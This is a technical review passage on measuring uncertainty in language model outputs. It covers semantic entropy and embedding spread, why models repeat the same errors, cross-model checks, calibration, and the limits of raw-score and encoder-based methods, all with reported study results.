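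The spread can be small for a bad output if the model has learned something false, if the sampled outputs vary less than they should given what the model has learned, or if the encoder represents the outputs as similar even though a reader would notice that they disagree.

### Repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and fifteen further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

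Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers in the test were all inconsistent, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all self-consistent. The second result is low almost by definition, because if every wrong answer has zero entropy, it can at best tie with a right one. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, so it cannot exceed 0.5. It reached 0.54 in one case, probably because the entropy was computed from a separate set of ten samples. SEU has the same ceiling when the wrong answers are word-for-word identical, and it can do worse when the encoder is sensitive to differences in wording.

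Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of this by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, with the same parameters and prompts. Each model answered every problem eight times. If $n$ of the answers to a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers coincide is

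$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five wrong answers, four of them identical, $C$ is 12/20, or 0.6. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems. The increase was almost as large when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so it is not merely due to reasoning leaving a different set of problems unsolved.

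Reasoning also made errors rarer, cutting the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. An error was more likely to recur with reasoning, as the average $C$ rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Multiplying each share by the average $C$ for that mode gives a rough estimate that repeated errors still became about half as common overall. A user of a stronger model will see fewer bad outputs, but the spread will detect a smaller share of them.

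Agreement on a multiple-choice letter can be even less informative. Althoubi reports a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement evidently came from a preference for a position in the list. Shuffling the options between samples would make this preference show up as spread in the chosen answers.

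### Checking against other models

Drawing more samples from a model will not expose an error that it makes every time, but another model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Hamidieh and colleagues address this cause directly with a cross-model score, which compares the embeddings of one model's answers with those of other models' answers. Among the 5% of answers with the least spread, wrong answers differed significantly more from the other models' answers than right ones did. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, adding the score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

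Disagreement between models does not show which one is wrong. Suppose a model's samples agree unanimously on each of 100 questions, and 10 of the answers are wrong, close to the rate that Arana and colleagues found. A second model disagrees with nine of those ten wrong answers, but it also gets 20% of the other 90 questions wrong. It therefore disagrees with 18 right answers as well, and only a third of its 27 disagreements are with wrong answers.

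Tan and colleagues have the second model read the answer instead of producing its own. They train a small classifier on the second model's internal states and combine its score with that of a similar classifier on the original model. On self-consistent errors, the original model's classifier alone had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86, and the combination reached 0.81 to 0.93. The method requires labelled answers, and when the second model is large, its classifier nearly replaces the original model's. When Qwen2.5 72B checked Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination gave the smaller model's classifier no weight.

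Cross-model checks fail when the models share the same error, and models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models sold by different companies agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

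The 60% and 9.6% figures are compatible. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and had the models answer in their own words, which allows many more wrong answers. Both results suggest choosing a comparison model from a different family and testing how often the two models make the same errors on questions like those the method will be used for.

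*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a figure that is more alarming but harder to interpret. It reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. If an error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, some of that correlation is unavoidable. Two ideal forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss.

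### Sampling that hides what the model does not know

A model's probabilities may reflect doubt about an answer even when every sample gives that answer. The simplest cause is a low sampling temperature. Suppose again that a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and 0.94 at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then raises the chance that fifteen samples all give that answer from 3.5% to 40%, although the answer is no more likely to be right. Some of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted at temperature 0.5 would probably have shown spread at temperature 1.

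With unlimited samples, lowering the temperature would not change how two such questions rank. An answer's probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.69, so its question would still have more spread than the one at 0.94. With only a few samples, the ranking gets worse because both questions often have a spread of exactly zero. This is consistent with SNNE having a lower AUROC at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

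#### When the shares of meanings can be taken at face value

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether a model's sampled outputs at temperature 1 vary as much as they should. They grouped 50 answers to each question by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if

$$P(\text{most common meaning is right} \mid \text{its share is } c) = c$$

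for every $c$. Of the questions on which 70% of the samples agree, for example, the majority answer should be right on 70%. Unanimous answers from such a model would almost always be right.

More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Model size made no noticeable difference to calibration. Small models gave more wrong answers, but their samples also disagreed more.

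The proposed explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer until they total 60% would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. The explanation assumes that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments. It also requires the model to be able to predict, before it generates the first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning.

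Step-by-step reasoning breaks that last condition, and base models accordingly became underconfident when they reasoned before answering the mathematics problems. On the easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. Reasoning can therefore leave too much spread on questions the model gets right, even though Althoubi found that it makes the wrong answers more alike.

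Calibration is also measured as an average over a set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. A base model can therefore be calibrated on ordinary trivia and still repeat falsehoods that many people have written down.

#### What later training changes

Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Many models trained this way were overconfident in the same experiments. In one series of Mistral 7B models, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimisation, was much worse calibrated.

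A calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, one of them is right, and their embeddings have a cosine of 0.5. If the model samples in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) and its expected SEU is 0.24. Always answering A maximises the expected reward for right answers, and the model is then right 60% of the time with an SEU of 0. Its accuracy has improved without any added knowledge, and the samples no longer reflect its uncertainty. Training methods often penalise large departures from the earlier model, which limits the narrowing but does not remove the incentive.

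Sampling at temperature 1 undoes only the narrowing caused by a low temperature. Kim and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2024) found less variety in code written by a language model than in the code it was trained on. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem, which was worse in models trained on human feedback. If the base version of a model is available, one can measure its spread instead, but the result describes what the base version knows, which later training may have changed.

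Developers can also make agreement part of the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) samples a group of answers during training, marks each against accepted answers and compares it with the rest of the group. One reward favours correct answers, and another adjusts agreement within the group to follow correctness. This addresses the narrowing during training, where it arises, but it requires accepted answers and access to the training process, so users of a finished model cannot apply it.

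#### Gaps in the training data

A related failure occurred in image generation when Gruber and Buettner cut the digit 0 to about 1% of the training data. The error appeared only as bias, while the variance between models kept falling. This is mode collapse, in which a generator neglects a rare part of its training data. Gruber and Buettner describe it as the reverse of overfitting, where variance rises and bias falls.

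The experiment does not show whether the spread of a single model's images, a separate quantity, grew or shrank. The speech experiment is more direct evidence that one model's spread can shrink where its fit is poor, because the worst sentences had the narrowest range of outputs. In the image case, more training images of the digit would help, as would reference images to compare with the outputs.

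### Using raw scores when all the samples agree

If all the sampled outputs agree, any further information has to come from somewhere else. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the raw scores that a language model computes for tokens before turning them into probabilities. They cluster the $n$ sampled answers by meaning, and the uncertainty of an answer in cluster $c$ is

$$U_c = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in c} \bar z_i$$

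where $\bar z_i$ is the average raw score of the tokens in answer $i$. This is minus the cluster's share of the answers multiplied by its average raw score. When all the answers share one meaning, the share is 1 and only the scores matter. A high raw score is supposed to indicate that the model met similar text often in training.

The test used Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese, and TriviaQA. The middle columns cover only the questions on which all the samples agreed:

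| Model and questions | Share right, samples agree | AUROC of Semantic Energy, samples agree | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

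Between 14% and 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so these models were far from calibrated over meanings. Semantic entropy is zero for all unanimous answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. Semantic Energy is modestly better at identifying the wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

The comparison doesn't show whether raw scores are better than ordinary token probabilities, which also differ from one unanimous answer to another. Tan and colleagues found that the average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors. That is somewhat lower than the AUROC of the raw scores, but the models and questions were mostly different.

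Raw scores also lack a fixed zero point. Scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 12 and 11. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which pair the model uses, yet Semantic Energy treats the second as much more certain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores behave like a measure of confidence only because of how developers initialise and regularise networks. (They describe the loss as indifferent to the scale of the scores. It is indifferent to adding a constant, whereas multiplying the scores changes the probabilities, as temperature does.)

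The method does not need the samples to differ, so it can help with repeated errors and narrowed sampling, but only where the model's scores are visible. A more confident score also may not go with a right answer. Althoubi found that higher log-probability went with right answers when Qwen3 8B answered directly, but with wrong ones when it reasoned first. Ma and colleagues report that Semantic Energy still did better than semantic entropy when the same model's reasoning was switched on. They used raw scores and factual questions, so both results can be right, but anyone who adds such a score to the spread should first test it in the mode they intend to use, with or without reasoning.

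### When the encoder hides the disagreement

Sometimes the samples disagree but their embeddings are close together, as with the treaty dated 1918 or 1919. A model that gives a different answer each time can then have less spread than one that always gives the correct answer. For example, five different years with pairwise cosines of 0.95 give an SEU of 0.05, while five wordings of the correct year with cosines of 0.90 give 0.10.

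A crude model of an encoder shows why a single changed fact can make so little difference. Let each word have its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and let the embedding of a sentence be the average of its word vectors. For sentences with no repeated words, the cosine is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. If a model splits its answers evenly between two texts, the results are:

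| The two texts | Cosine | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words each, one name or year different | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Nine words, and the same sentence with "not" added | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ten words each, same meaning, half the words shared | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A bare year and a different bare year | 0 | 0.50 |

Negation gives the worst result because it adds a word without removing any. Real encoders use context and are trained to place paraphrases close together, so they should do much better on the third row. They will do better on the first two only if they were also trained to separate sentences that are almost identical but state different facts.

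A simple remedy for the problem in the last row may be to embed only the part of the output that answers the question. For factual questions, this can be done by asking the model for short answers. Arana and colleagues extract the final number or option letter and check for exact matches, so they need no encoder. For longer text, an entailment model can detect a contradiction between two similar sentences, but it also fails to recognize some paraphrases as equivalent.

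Changing the encoder is the other option. Gruber and Buettner improved their already good results with kernel entropy by trying other encoders. The two larger encoders that Nguyen and colleagues tried made their scores slightly worse, so size is a poor guide to choosing an encoder. Both results cover whole question sets and do not isolate dates, names or negation. Bera and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between embeddings can miss subtle factual errors, but they do not measure how often.

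A simple, direct way to test an encoder is to take a hundred typical answers, write a paraphrase of each, and make a copy of each with one fact changed or negated. A suitable encoder will nearly always place the paraphrase closer to the original than the altered copy is. If it often does the reverse, triples of the same kind can be used to train a better one. This may not help with long outputs, because an encoder that is more sensitive to facts will also be sensitive to incidental details that vary between equally good answers. No encoder can reveal an error that all the samples share.
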